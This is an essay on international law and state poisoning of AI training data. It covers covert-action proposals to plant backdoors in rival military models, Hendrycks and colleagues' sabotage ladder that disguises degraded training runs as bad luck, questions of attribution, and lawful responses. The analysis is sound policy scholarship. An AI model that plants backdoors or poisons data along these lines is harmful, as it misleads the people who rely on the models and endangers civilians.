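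### A bomb part for Iran

In Operation Merlin, the CIA prepared flawed plans for a nuclear weapon component to pass to Iran. CIA cables from 1997 and 1998, released as trial exhibits in *United States of America v. Jeffrey Alexander Sterling* (2015), describe the preparations. Experts at an American national laboratory copied the design of a Russian firing set, which triggers the weapon, and hid numerous flaws in the copy. An engineer who knew Russian warheads was to offer the plans to Iran, and his CIA handlers were to keep him from suspecting that they were defective. The officers hoped to send Iran's weapons programme "down blind alleys" and waste its time and money.

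They tested the deception on other specialists at the laboratory, who had more than 200 years of combined experience and did not know about the sabotage. After three months, the specialists had fixed some of the flaws and got a version working on a laboratory bench, but they never suspected that anyone had tampered with the design. The working version did not worry the CIA officers, who thought an Iranian team that got as far would gain false confidence, spend even more and blame its later failures on its own inexperience.

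The test also shows how such an operation can backfire. The plans had to be mostly good to be convincing, and skilled people turned them into something that partly worked. A state that publishes a large, useful dataset with a few poisoned examples takes a similar risk, because its rival also gets the good data.

Merlin is also a weaker legal precedent than it looks, because Iran had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. It was therefore not free to decide whether to have a weapons programme, and obstructing one was hardly a prohibited intervention. No comparable treaty bars an army from training an image classifier.

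### Does it matter that the victim took the bait?

Line X went looking for the chips, much as the developers in Case C collect the articles themselves. The fact that victims obtain the material themselves helps the poisoner where the law depends on access or territory, but much less where it depends on consequences. Suppose a state publishes a dataset of altered dosing records, a foreign hospital downloads it to train a model, and patients die. The hospital agreed to take the records but not the alterations, which it knew nothing about. The state could foresee the deaths as easily as the agents in Case B could.

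The victim's own conduct affects how good the excuse is. The CIA aimed its altered chips at a spy network, so it could say that honest buyers were safe. A hospital that downloads a public dataset has stolen nothing, and neither have the many others who download it. A state that poisons public data therefore has a worse excuse than the CIA had. The excuse is best for a defence ministry that leaves corrupted data on its own closed network, where only an intruder would find them.

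### Poisoning as covert action

Conti wants the United States to poison its rivals' military data as a matter of policy. In Articles of War, he recommends recruiting an engineer who works for the adversary, ideally to create a lasting backdoor. He considers this method the riskiest but also the most likely to succeed.

Conti's legal basis is Title 50 of the United States Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government openly acknowledging its role. The president must approve each operation in a formal finding and notify Congress. These rules determine which American officials may order an operation, but not whether it is lawful towards China, because a state can't use its own law to excuse a breach of international law. Conti cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan as a model of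 cooperation between agencies under Title 50. Pakistan had not consented to the raid, and American law could not give consent on its behalf.

Conti would also voluntarily follow some principles of the law of war. Planners would poison only military systems, choose triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, and look for a concrete military advantage. He accepts that none of this is binding in peacetime.

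The practical case for Conti's proposal is fairly good. Poisoning data takes little effort compared with detecting it, and an army that stops trusting its targeting software may go back to slower human decisions. Conti also acknowledges the risks. Rivals can poison American data in return, and the United States is especially exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign datasets. If a poisoned system kills civilians, the rival may blame Washington.

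Washington might deserve some of that blame. Conti wants enemy drones to misidentify American vehicles, but a drone that can't recognise a tank might also mistake a bus for one. He replies that planners can choose narrow triggers. But planners usually can't test the finished system, because the enemy has it. Legal and technical experts at a November 2025 workshop agreed that the effects of poisoning an adversary's AI could be hard to foresee, according to Articles of War's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026).

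### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose sabotage on a larger scale, aimed at projects to build superintelligence. They define this as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If one state seems close to building it, they argue, rivals must fear that that state will either dominate them or lose control of the system, so they will try to disable the project. They expect the threat of sabotage to discourage any state from bidding for dominance, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation discourages a first strike. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

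Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly degrade the training process. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres, physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. Covert sabotage suits the early stages because training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a poor result looks like bad luck. To limit the danger, they want states to make the ladder clear to one another, build large data centres far from cities, and use inspections to separate threatening projects from ordinary consumer services.

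The best argument for treating sabotage as normal is that the alternatives may be worse. If a government must choose between corrupting a dataset and bombing a data centre, it should corrupt the dataset, which is also much easier to defend in law. But governments rarely know that these are their only two choices, and a plan that treats sabotage as normal makes it easier for them to stop looking for others.

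Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because sabotage can't deter a state that mistakes it for bad luck. The general threat may be public even if each operation is secret, but then a government whose training run fails for ordinary reasons may suspect sabotage and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want a clear escalation ladder partly to prevent such misreadings, but a ladder doesn't help a government that can't tell whether it has been sabotaged.

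The proposal rests on strategy rather than international law, and making the threat openly weakens its legal position. A state that announces "stop this project or we will ruin it" has made the kind of demand that was missing in Case D, so coercion is easier to prove. If the threat extends to missiles, it may also break the ban on threatening force. The saboteur would also struggle to plead self-defence. Even Corn and Jensen, who favour a permissive reading, think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force.

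Civilians are at risk under either proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues would spare consumer services, but developers often build those services on the same general-purpose model that worries the rival. A government that poisons the model's pretraining data can't confine the effects to military users.

### Is poisoning different from older sabotage?

White argues in Articles of War that poisoning training data is legally different from blowing up a bridge, even if the strategic purpose is the same, because the harm comes late, civilians and soldiers share the data, and the damage is hard to undo.

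Delay is the weakest of the three differences. It distinguishes poisoning from most sabotage, but not from its closest precedents, such as the Farewell chips, which were also meant to fail long after delivery. White says poisoned data are extremely difficult or impossible to remove completely once a model has learned from them, but the experiments support this only in some cases.

A better reason is that data is shared. Sabotage has always harmed civilians too, and the tractor factory was hardly a military target. But a flawed turbine damages one pipeline, whereas anyone can easily copy a poisoned dataset and train another model on it. A saboteur usually knows where the turbine is, but a poisoner may never learn who else has used the data.

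White's remedy is the Martens Clause, under which people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience even where no treaty rule covers their case. White would apply it in peacetime too, asking whether the poisoner could foresee harm, whether civilians depend on the system, and whether anyone can reverse or control the effects. By these standards the hospital operation in Case B is indefensible. The altered labels in Case A are less clearly objectionable, provided they stay in a military classifier.

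The orthodox objection is that the clause applies only within the law of war. White answers that the clause's text refers to "cases not covered", not to war as such, and that the International Court of Justice used it in 1996 to reason about a new technology, nuclear weapons. This answer is not very persuasive, because the clause appears in treaties about war and the court was discussing the use of weapons in war.

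He could draw better support from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. The court held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about a minefield in its waters, relying partly on elementary considerations of humanity, which it called even more exacting in peace than in war. A state that knows it has poisoned a hospital's data and says nothing is in a similar position. But it is easier to condemn plain cruelty on such grounds than to decide doubtful cases, and White concedes that the Martens Clause supplies no clear-cut rules and does not solve the problems of attribution and enforcement. For now, the clause is mainly useful as a reason for a government's lawyers to object before an operation starts.

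### Harmful hidden functions

In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. One is that states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of technology supply chains and try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions".

A backdoor is plainly a harmful hidden function. The norm was written with hardware and software in mind, and a model is software whose supply chain includes its training data. The norm fits a backdoored air defence model very well. It fits Case D less well because, although the insider corrupted the supply chain, a model that simply performs badly has no hidden function. It has little to do with the articles in Case C.

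As Austria stresses in the text on the Cyber Law Toolkit, these norms are not binding and complement the law without changing it. A victim can therefore condemn a state for ignoring the norm, but can't take countermeasures on that ground alone. The norm still matters to the argument about sabotage, because governments that have agreed to discourage hidden functions can't easily claim that planting them is accepted practice.

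### Once a war has begun

If the two states are already at war, the law of war applies, and it restricts poisoning much less. Armies may deceive each other, and corrupting the data behind an enemy's targeting system may be as lawful as using a decoy. According to White, poisoning may count as an attack if the poisoner can reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage, even after a delay. If it does, the poisoner must aim at military targets, take precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians. Poisoning the hospital data in Case B to injure patients would be unlawful in any war.

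The law is less clear about what protects civilian data when nobody is hurt. It forbids attacks on civilian "objects", but lawyers disagree about whether data count as objects. Some would protect only essential data. Others distinguish content, such as training data, from the programs that process it. If data aren't objects, an enemy could ruin the civilian language model in Case D without breaking the main rules on targeting. Some participants in a workshop reported by Articles of War thought the current reading of "object" was too narrow for societies that depend so heavily on data.

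An insider who corrupts an enemy army's training data during a war could also lose protection from attack, as civilians do while they take a direct part in hostilities. Most participants thought that a civilian who no longer controls or oversees an AI cyber tool has stopped taking part, and compared this to someone who has laid a roadside bomb and left. On that view, an insider who has handed in the false labels and gone home is no longer a lawful target, unless the enemy expects him to do it again. A court could still try him for sabotage.

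The law of war doesn't apply retroactively to poisoning done in peacetime. If the agents in Case A changed the labels two years before the fighting began, whether that act was lawful still depends on the peacetime rules on force, intervention and sovereignty.

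## Which state is responsible, which is injured, and when is the law broken?

All four cases assume that a foreign state did the poisoning. A real victim would start with some strange records. It would have to find out who altered them, and then show that the law treats that person's act as the act of a state. Lawyers call this last step attribution and take the rules for it from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Crawford's *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* describes the Articles as the product of nearly forty years' work.

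Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits a wrong when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments generally treat their rules on attribution as customary international law. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) cites a UN survey that found 163 cases referring to the Articles between 2001 and early 2016.

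Engineers and politicians use the word "attribution" differently. Technical attribution means tracing an operation to particular machines, methods and people. *Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Spáčil, 2024) finds that investigators have become much better at it, partly because they share information about attackers. Political attribution is a government's public accusation, which may rest on secret intelligence and need not satisfy any legal test. In a statement that CCDCOE reproduces, Canada says that a government need not publish the basis for such an accusation. Chen and colleagues found no national position that makes disclosure a legal duty. Russia has urged governments not to accuse anyone publicly without technical evidence.

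### The officer and the contractor

Attribution is easiest when the poisoner is an intelligence officer. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official capacity is the state's own act, however junior the official. Under Article 7, this holds even if the official disobeyed orders. In the *Caire* case of 1929, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means the state had given them. So if the agents in Case B had orders only to copy the hospital's records but altered them on their own initiative, their state would still be responsible for the alteration. It would not be responsible for an officer who poisoned the data at home one weekend because a rival software company had paid him.

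A state can be responsible for a hired contractor's actions under either of two rules. Article 5 covers a private body that national law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm with a legal mandate to defend government networks. The state is then responsible even if the firm exceeds its instructions, provided the firm was acting in its official role. Most hired hackers have no such mandate, so the victim state must rely on Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular operation. Chen and colleagues give the example of a state that secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a widely used program, oversees the work and makes sure the program reaches its targets. The example would need little change if the company were hired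 to poison a dataset instead.

A state may have an excuse for a contractor's act that it would not have for its own officer's. If it told the contractor to copy the medical records and he altered them instead, the International Law Commission would ask whether the alteration was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Altering medical data goes well beyond copying them. But if the state had effective control of the operation, the contractor's act still counts as the state's, even if he ignored particular instructions.

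The insider in Case D falls under Article 8 if the foreign state told him to degrade the data. It makes little difference if he is a civil servant of the target state, because the Commission says a state that bribes another state's official to perform an official act is responsible for that act. The Commission's authorities for Article 8 include the claims over the 1916 explosion in New York harbour. A claims commission was still ruling on them in 1939, which suggests that proving sabotage can take many years.

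### The volunteer and the website company

A patriotic volunteer poisons a rival country's data because he thinks his government would like it. His act is not his government's. Chen and colleagues write that sympathy, encouragement, shelter, money and even tools are not enough under Article 8. (The Commission does mention "volunteers" as people whose conduct may be attributable, but it means those whom a state sends abroad.)

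The government can still become responsible later, because under Article 11 a private act becomes the state's if the state acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue, and the International Court of Justice held that this turned it into an act of Iran. Praise alone, such as a president calling the volunteer a hero, is not enough. But if the president says that the state will keep the volunteer's access open until the rival gives way, the state has probably adopted the poisoning. Where a state adopts an act clearly and without reservation, the Commission sees good reason to hold it responsible from when the act began.

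A nominally private network of websites is the hardest of the four cases. In *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations*, Bayer (2025) describes the Internet Research Agency, which ran much of Russia's 2016 campaign, as privately owned but effectively state-controlled. That description doesn't settle whether the agency's conduct is legally attributable to Russia. Even full state ownership of a company is not enough to attribute its conduct to the state. The Commission cites a case in which a state-owned oil company seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to the state because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure.

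Courts have disagreed about how much control over a group makes a state responsible for its acts. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the specific operations in which the contras had allegedly broken the law, and decided that heavy American funding did not show it. In the *Tadić* case of 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control" for an organised armed group, which meant financing and equipping the group and also helping to plan and supervise its operations. The International Court of Justice rejected this test for state responsibility in 2007, saying that it stretched the link between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point".

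A government might pay the wages at a company that owns a hundred news sites and choose which countries it writes about, while the editors decide what to publish and where to plant it. Overall control might cover this, though the test was made for armed groups and would need adapting to web editors. Effective control probably would not, unless the victim could show that officials ran the effort to plant text for AI developers. Bayer reports the *Tadić* judges' worry that a strict test lets states escape responsibility by using private actors, and this example shows that the worry is justified. But a loose test would make governments answerable for every broadcaster they subsidise. Chen and colleagues think overall control may become a special rule for cyber operations, but that it is too early to say it has. A victim should therefore still expect to face the effective control test.

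The victim state could instead complain about what the government itself did, as Nicaragua did over American support for the contras. That claim would be harder to make here because paying a publisher, unlike arming rebels, is usually lawful.

### What can a poisoned dataset prove?

In Case B, a protected backup would show which records the agents changed, and server logs might show when, through which account and from which address. The choice of fields is evidence of intent and may also show that the culprit knew how the hospital's engineers worked.

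None of this normally identifies a government. The account may be stolen, the address may belong to a hijacked computer in a third country, and after eight months the hospital may have deleted the logs. The trained model helps even less, because its parameters don't record who wrote which example. Hershkovitz calls forensic attribution immature and costly. He also points out that poisoning often takes less skill and access than a conventional cyber operation, so an investigator can't rule out criminals or business rivals just because the attack succeeded. If the attacker published the poisoned data online, there was no break-in to investigate, but the websites have owners, hosting bills and registration records.

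The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal required a claimant to "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". A dataset can help to identify the actors, but evidence of their association with a state usually has to come from other sources, such as payments, intercepted messages or a defector.

A victim may try to get that evidence by breaking into the suspect's computers. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice condemned Britain's unlawful collection of evidence in Albanian waters but relied on that evidence. Chen and her co-authors disagree among themselves about whether governments may use such evidence outside court. The Chinese lawyers think it should not support a public accusation. The Europeans think a state may use it but must answer separately for the intrusion. The European view is closer to what the court did.

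### How sure must the victim be?

The state that makes the claim normally has to prove it. Some writers would instead require the state whose computers the attack came from to prove its innocence, since it has better access to the facts. Chen and colleagues find no such rule in existing law, and a 2015 UN expert report warned that an operation's apparent origin may not be enough to attribute it to a state.

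International courts have no single standard of proof. The lowest standard is *prima facie* evidence, which is enough unless the other side rebuts it. A preponderance of the evidence means the claim is more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence makes it highly probable, and proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no rational alternative. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, a standard close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

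Judges don't assign percentages to standards of proof, but a number helps to compare them. If analysts are 70% confident that a certain government altered the hospital's records, they have a preponderance of the evidence, but probably not clear and convincing evidence, and they are far from full proof. The common view is that the standard should rise with the gravity of the accusation or of the planned response. An accusation that a state killed patients would need better evidence than a complaint that it altered some labels, even though the dataset might provide equally little evidence in both cases.

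Governments that act outside court describe their standard more loosely. CCDCOE's *Attribution* summarises it as what a reasonable state would do in similar circumstances. Germany refers to "a sufficient level of confidence" and the Czech Republic to "a sufficient degree of certainty". Estonia wants reasonable, not absolute, certainty, and Brazil insists that technical difficulty does not justify a lower standard. These phrases would not help a government much in deciding whether a 70% estimate is enough. The European lawyers on Chen's team think that the law sets no standard here, and that a government bears the risk of being wrong.

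### One model, fifty countries

In a variant of Case B, a Canadian company supplies the dosing model. It trains the model in Canada but keeps the patient records on servers in Ireland, where foreign agents alter them. Hospitals in fifty other countries use the finished model, which injures patients in two of them, Brazil and Kenya. Hospitals in eighteen more countries hear the news and switch the model off, and those in the other thirty keep using it without noticing anything.

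Several states may be injured, and they can have different claims. Under Article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which states count as injured depends mainly on whom the broken obligation protected.

Brazil and Kenya have the best claims, because people were harmed on their territory. Under Article 46, each can claim separately. The eighteen countries that switched the model off can use Austria's argument that forcing a state to shut down a system violates its sovereignty, provided the shutdown was necessary. The other thirty have the same defective model but no visible loss, so their claim depends on whether a hidden defect already counts as lost functionality.

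Ireland, where the server is located, has a claim if unauthorised access alone violates sovereignty, but little basis for one if the law requires harmful effects.

In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice held that the right to claim for a wrong done to a company generally belongs to the state where it is incorporated, not to the states of its shareholders. Canada can therefore generally bring a claim on behalf of the Canadian company, but it must still identify a rule that the poisoner broke. A better argument than nationality is that the corrupted records produced a defective model on computers in Canada. If the company had rented its training computers in Norway, Norway would have that argument instead.

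If the agents wanted to disrupt only Brazil's health service, Kenya probably has no good claim of prohibited intervention. It could still argue that the poisoning violated its sovereignty, and perhaps that it broke the ban on force if Kenyan patients were seriously injured.

States that suffered no harm may have a limited role. Article 48 lets any state object to the breach of an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, and the court in *Barcelona Traction* gave the ban on aggression as an example of such an obligation. If the poisoning was grave enough to violate that ban, even the thirty unharmed countries could demand that it stop, but they could not claim compensation for themselves.

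### When did the breach happen?

The date of the breach matters because a state is responsible only for breaking an obligation that bound it at the time. The date can also decide whether a court has jurisdiction. The International Law Commission offers no general formula for determining it, since it depends on what each obligation forbids. If we add dates to the original Case B, the possible dates of breach are as follows.

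| Date | Event | Why a breach might occur then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Agents alter the records | Unauthorised access violates pure sovereignty. An attempt at coercion may already be an intervention. |
| 1 April | The network trains its model | A defective model may count as lost functionality under the effects-based approach. |
| 1 June | Staff start to use the model | The state may now have lost some control over a public service, if the model is important enough. |
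| 10 September | 40 patients receive wrong doses | Injury violates sovereignty under the effects-based approach. Serious injury or death may make the operation a use of force. |

One operation can therefore break different rules on different days. If the ban on force depends on effects, the better date for a use of force is September, even though the agents acted only in January. An accused state might object that nobody was hurt when it acted, but one element of the breach is missing until the effects occur. The same reasoning applies to the dormant backdoor in the air defence model. If a state plants it in 2026 and it first lets a bomber through in 2031, the intrusion may violate sovereignty in 2026, while any use of force dates from 2031.

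Whether a new treaty was breached could depend on which date is chosen. If a convention against tampering with medical data entered into force on 1 July, the January alteration would not breach it. But if the convention also forbade injuring patients through corrupted data, the victim could argue that the September injuries were a new violation. In *Lovelace v. Canada*, the UN Human Rights Committee similarly declined to examine a woman's loss of her legal status as an Indian in 1970, before the relevant treaty bound Canada, but did examine effects of that loss that continued afterwards.

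Article 14 separates a completed breach from a continuing one. A completed breach occurs when the state performs the act, even if the effects last. The Commission's examples include torture, which may cause pain for years after it has stopped. A continuing breach lasts as long as the wrongful conduct does, as when a state keeps troops in another country without its consent.

Altering the records looks like a completed act, and the corrupted dataset and bad model are its lasting effects, however long they survive. A false record stays in place without maintenance, unlike troops, so a victim would have difficulty comparing a hidden backdoor to troops who never leave. The comparison works better if the agents keep their access to the server or corrupt new records every week. A state that leaves a false polling date on its own website is also continuing its conduct, but the copies inside other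 people's models are effects.

The distinction matters because a state must stop a continuing breach. If the breach is complete, the victim has to ask for reparation instead, which for a hospital might usefully include a list of the altered records.

### When the poisoner is private or unknown

A victim that can't attribute the poisoning to a state may still have a claim against the state it came from. In *Corfu Channel*, the court never established who had laid the mines that British warships struck off Albania in 1946. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about the mines, because Albania must have known they were there. The judgment rests partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers usually call this due diligence.

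Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France, the Netherlands and Estonia accept that it does, and the *Tallinn Manual* includes it as Rule 6. The United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that states have yet accepted a specific rule for cyber operations. The United Kingdom argues that UN experts listed the idea among voluntary norms in 2015, which suggests that states did not think it was already law. But the court in 1949 applied a general principle, not a rule about mines, and a general principle doesn't need a separate version for each technology. The doubters have a stronger case about what the duty requires. A government can't inspect all the traffic on its country's servers, and most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought it had no general duty to monitor or prevent. The European lawyers on Chen's team similarly say that a state must at least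 stop an ongoing wrongful operation.

The duty partly covers the case of the patriotic volunteer, which Article 8 leaves out. If the hospital's government tells his government that he is altering patient records, and the police do nothing, his government is responsible for its own inaction. Iran was responsible on the same basis for failing to protect the US embassy, before it adopted the occupation as its own. If the culprit is unknown, the victim needs to show only that the operation was using a particular country's territory and that the country's government knew about it.

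Knowledge can also be hard to prove. The court in *Corfu Channel* said that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but it let a victim rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the other state controls the place where the evidence is. Albania had been watching its coast closely, and few governments monitor every rented server that closely. A formal notice from the victim is the simplest way to establish knowledge, but the victim must first discover the poison.

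The *Tallinn Manual* also limits the duty to operations with serious adverse consequences for another state, and a dormant backdoor may not have had any yet. The duty is of little use against ordinary propaganda either, because planted articles would often be lawful even if the government had published them itself.

The resulting claim is also smaller than a claim for the poisoning itself. Suppose a third country's government learns on 1 August that criminals used a server in its territory to alter the hospital's records in January. It can't undo the alteration, but it can warn the hospital. If it doesn't, and the 40 patients receive wrong doses on 10 September, it is responsible for failing to give a warning that would have let the hospital switch the model off in time.

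## How may the injured state lawfully respond?

A state that finds its training data has been poisoned can respond in many ways without breaking any rule. It needs a legal excuse only for a response that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty or disabling a foreign server. Force is lawful only in self-defence against an armed attack, and few poisoning operations will amount to one.

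### Filtering, accusing and prosecuting

Any developer may leave data out of its training set. *TildeOpen LLM* reports excluding web domains that regulators in the EU, such as Latvia's media council, had banned for spreading propaganda. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the developers sorted it into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The method is easy to apply but crude, because it presumably also deleted honest Russian reporting on the war.

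A filter can't help a model that has already learned from the data, and a list of banned websites would not have stopped the insider in Case D. A model with filtered training data can also still pick up false claims through web search. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on subjects that mainstream media had barely covered. Each model gave 128 answers on contested topics, and about 70% of the answers repeated false or disputed claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. The rate applies to these gaps in coverage, not to ordinary questions. GDI suggests a regularly updated exclusion list of sites run by hostile states.

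The victim can also accuse the poisoner publicly or bring criminal charges. Kurosaki notes that the United States has charged state-linked hackers since 2014, when it indicted Chinese army officers, but that charges penalize hackers after the attack and don't protect the data. Charges are more useful in Case D, where the insider presumably lives in the victim's country. Prosecutors there could offer him a lighter sentence if he identifies the examples he degraded.

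### When does a sanction need an excuse?

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. Examples in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) include limiting diplomatic contacts, imposing an embargo and withdrawing voluntary aid. The Commission calls the word "sanction" imprecise, and whether a measure called a sanction is lawful depends on what the injured state owes the target state.

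A state may expel a diplomat without giving reasons and may refuse entry to a foreign hacker. Neither step normally needs a legal justification, but banning the other state's airline does if an air services agreement guarantees the flights. Freezing a private company's bank account usually breaks no obligation unless an investment treaty protects the company. Freezing a foreign state's own assets may break several obligations.

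Trade measures are risky because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed to use its procedures for trade disputes. ILSA's *Countermeasures* describes how Mexico defended a tax on soft drinks as a way to make the United States comply with a regional trade agreement. A WTO panel rejected this defence in 2005, holding that the exception Mexico relied on covers enforcement within a country, not pressure on another state. A government that responds to poisoning with a punitive tariff could lose a WTO case for the same reason.

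### Sanctions against the website networks

In July 2025 the EU sanctioned TigerWeb, the Crimea-based company that runs the Pravda network, and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. Of the listings described here, this comes closest to a sanction for poisoning AI data, but the Council of the European Union didn't mention AI in the reasons it gave in *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2025). It accused the company of spreading pro-Russian content in several Western countries and taking part in information manipulation.

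In December 2025, the EU put John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Russia, on its sanctions list. NewsGuard had reported earlier that year that he told a meeting in Moscow that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. That statement is much better evidence of purpose than a badly designed website. But *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (Council of the European Union, 2025) bases his listing on fake news sites, deepfakes and attempts to influence elections, not on training data.

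These listings don't depend on a finding that Russia broke international law, so they are suitable for a case like Case C, in which publishing the articles may have been lawful. For the same reason, they are weak evidence that governments consider such publishing unlawful.

Sanctions have had mixed practical effects. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026) reports that two websites, Euromore and Golos, stopped regular operations after Britain listed them in December 2025. By May 2026 Britain had listed two more, Euroview and Govorit, which it says continued their work. *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026) describes a further round in November 2026 against the Social Design Agency, the firm behind Doppelgänger. The firm had been under other EU sanctions since 2023. The new listing also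 allows the EU to ban transactions involving servers and network equipment, which could make it harder to replace a website.

Sanctions on a publisher also don't remove its articles from chatbots. Most chatbots still give users access to content from Russian outlets that the EU has sanctioned, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

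### The conditions for a countermeasure

If these measures fail, the injured state may consider a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make a wrongdoing state comply with its obligations. Article 22 of the Articles on State Responsibility excuses such acts if they meet the conditions in Articles 49 to 53.

A state may take countermeasures only against a state whose breach of international law injured it. An unfriendly act is not enough, so a state can't suspend a treaty merely because a rival published slanted articles. The countermeasure must also be directed at the responsible state. If it breaks an obligation to a third state, it remains unlawful towards that state. Incidental losses don't violate this requirement, so an importer that goes bankrupt because its government suspended a trade agreement can't complain on this ground.

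Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the wrongdoer to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. If it must act urgently to preserve its rights, Article 52 lets it skip the announcement and the offer, but not the call to comply. Some governments want more freedom in cyberspace, because a warning would let the other side secure its systems. Jeremy Wright, as UK Attorney General, said in 2018 that Britain did not accept that it must always give notice. The concern is reasonable when the countermeasure is an operation against a server, but it hardly applies to suspending a treaty.

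The measure must also be proportionate. Article 51 of the same Articles (not the UN Charter's Article 51 on self-defence) requires it to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights involved. This leaves much to judgement, as two decisions show. In 1978 France stopped Pan Am from switching passengers to a smaller aircraft in London on the way to Paris, and the United States moved to stop some Air France flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted the American response, although it might have caused greater losses than the original breach. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate.

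A countermeasure may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights, or infringe the inviolability of diplomats, embassies or their archives. An injured state that suspects an embassy of directing the insider therefore may not search the responsible diplomat's office, but it may expel him.

The injured state should choose a reversible measure where it can, and it must stop once the wrongdoer has complied. The International Law Commission explains that such measures are meant to induce the wrongdoer to comply, not to punish it, and that causing irreparable damage could amount to punishment. But the duty to choose reversible measures is not absolute, because some effects can't be undone.

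The response need not take the same form as the wrongful act. ComplexDiscovery reports that NATO allies accept non-cyber responses to cyber operations, and cyber responses to non-cyber ones. The Commission agrees that the form can differ, but thinks a measure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns an obligation closely related to the one breached.

### What is left to demand once the poisoning is over?

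An injured state may use countermeasures both to stop wrongful conduct and to obtain reparation, which means repairing the harm as well as paying for it. The Commission rejects limiting countermeasures to stopping wrongful conduct because that would protect any state that finished its wrongful act quickly. Under such a limit, a victim of data poisoning usually could not use countermeasures, because altering a dataset may take an afternoon and the victim may not discover it for a year.

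The most useful repair for poisoned data is often information about the poisoning. Suppose the dataset in Case D contains 10 million examples and the insider degraded 300,000 of them. If the engineers can't identify the degraded examples, they may have to discard or recheck the whole dataset. An accurate list would let them delete only the affected 3%. In Case B, the hospital would also want the original values of the altered records. For a backdoor, the victim would want to know the trigger so that engineers could test every model trained on the data.

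The wrongdoer might provide a false list of its alterations, or leave out those it still hopes to use. The victim should check a sample of the list against backups and train a small model on the cleaned data before relying on the rest. A government may also refuse to provide a detailed list because it would look like a confession. The two sides could agree that the disclosure admits no liability, as companies do when they settle lawsuits without admitting fault.

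The Commission considers it highly unlikely that the injured state could take countermeasures just because it received no apology, if the wrongdoer has stopped, disclosed the alterations and paid compensation.

### Case D, from discovery to response

Suppose engineers find the degraded examples in March. They preserve the dataset and its access logs before repairing anything, because the government will need evidence. In April the police arrest the insider and find payments and written instructions from an intelligence officer at a foreign embassy. The government expels the officer and publicly accuses his state. Both steps are lawful without any special justification.

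In May it calls on the foreign state to identify the altered data, pay the $200 million repair cost and end any remaining access to the project. The other government denies everything. In June the victim announces that it will take a countermeasure and offers talks. It has three options:

| | Suspend a treaty obligation | Disable the server | Poison data in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it induce compliance? | Yes, the cost is visible and the victim can end it | Yes, if the server is still in use | Not while it remains secret |
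| Can the victim reverse it? | Easily | Usually, if it blocks access and deletes nothing | Often not, once a model has learned from the data |
| Is it proportionate? | The victim can estimate the cost beforehand | Depends on what else the server does | Very hard to predict |
| Might it harm third states? | Rarely | Yes, if the server is abroad or has other users | Yes, if others copy the data |

**Suspending a treaty obligation** is the safest choice. Suppose a treaty gives the responsible state's scientists time on the injured state's national supercomputer. Suspending that access puts pressure on the responsible state and is somewhat related to the wrong, since both concern computing research. If the time is worth $3 million a month, a six-month suspension would cost the responsible state $18 million, well below the injured state's own loss. The injured state can restore access the same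 day the responsible state complies. Before suspending access, the injured state must check that the treaty doesn't forbid it, and it must still take part in any arbitration the treaty requires.

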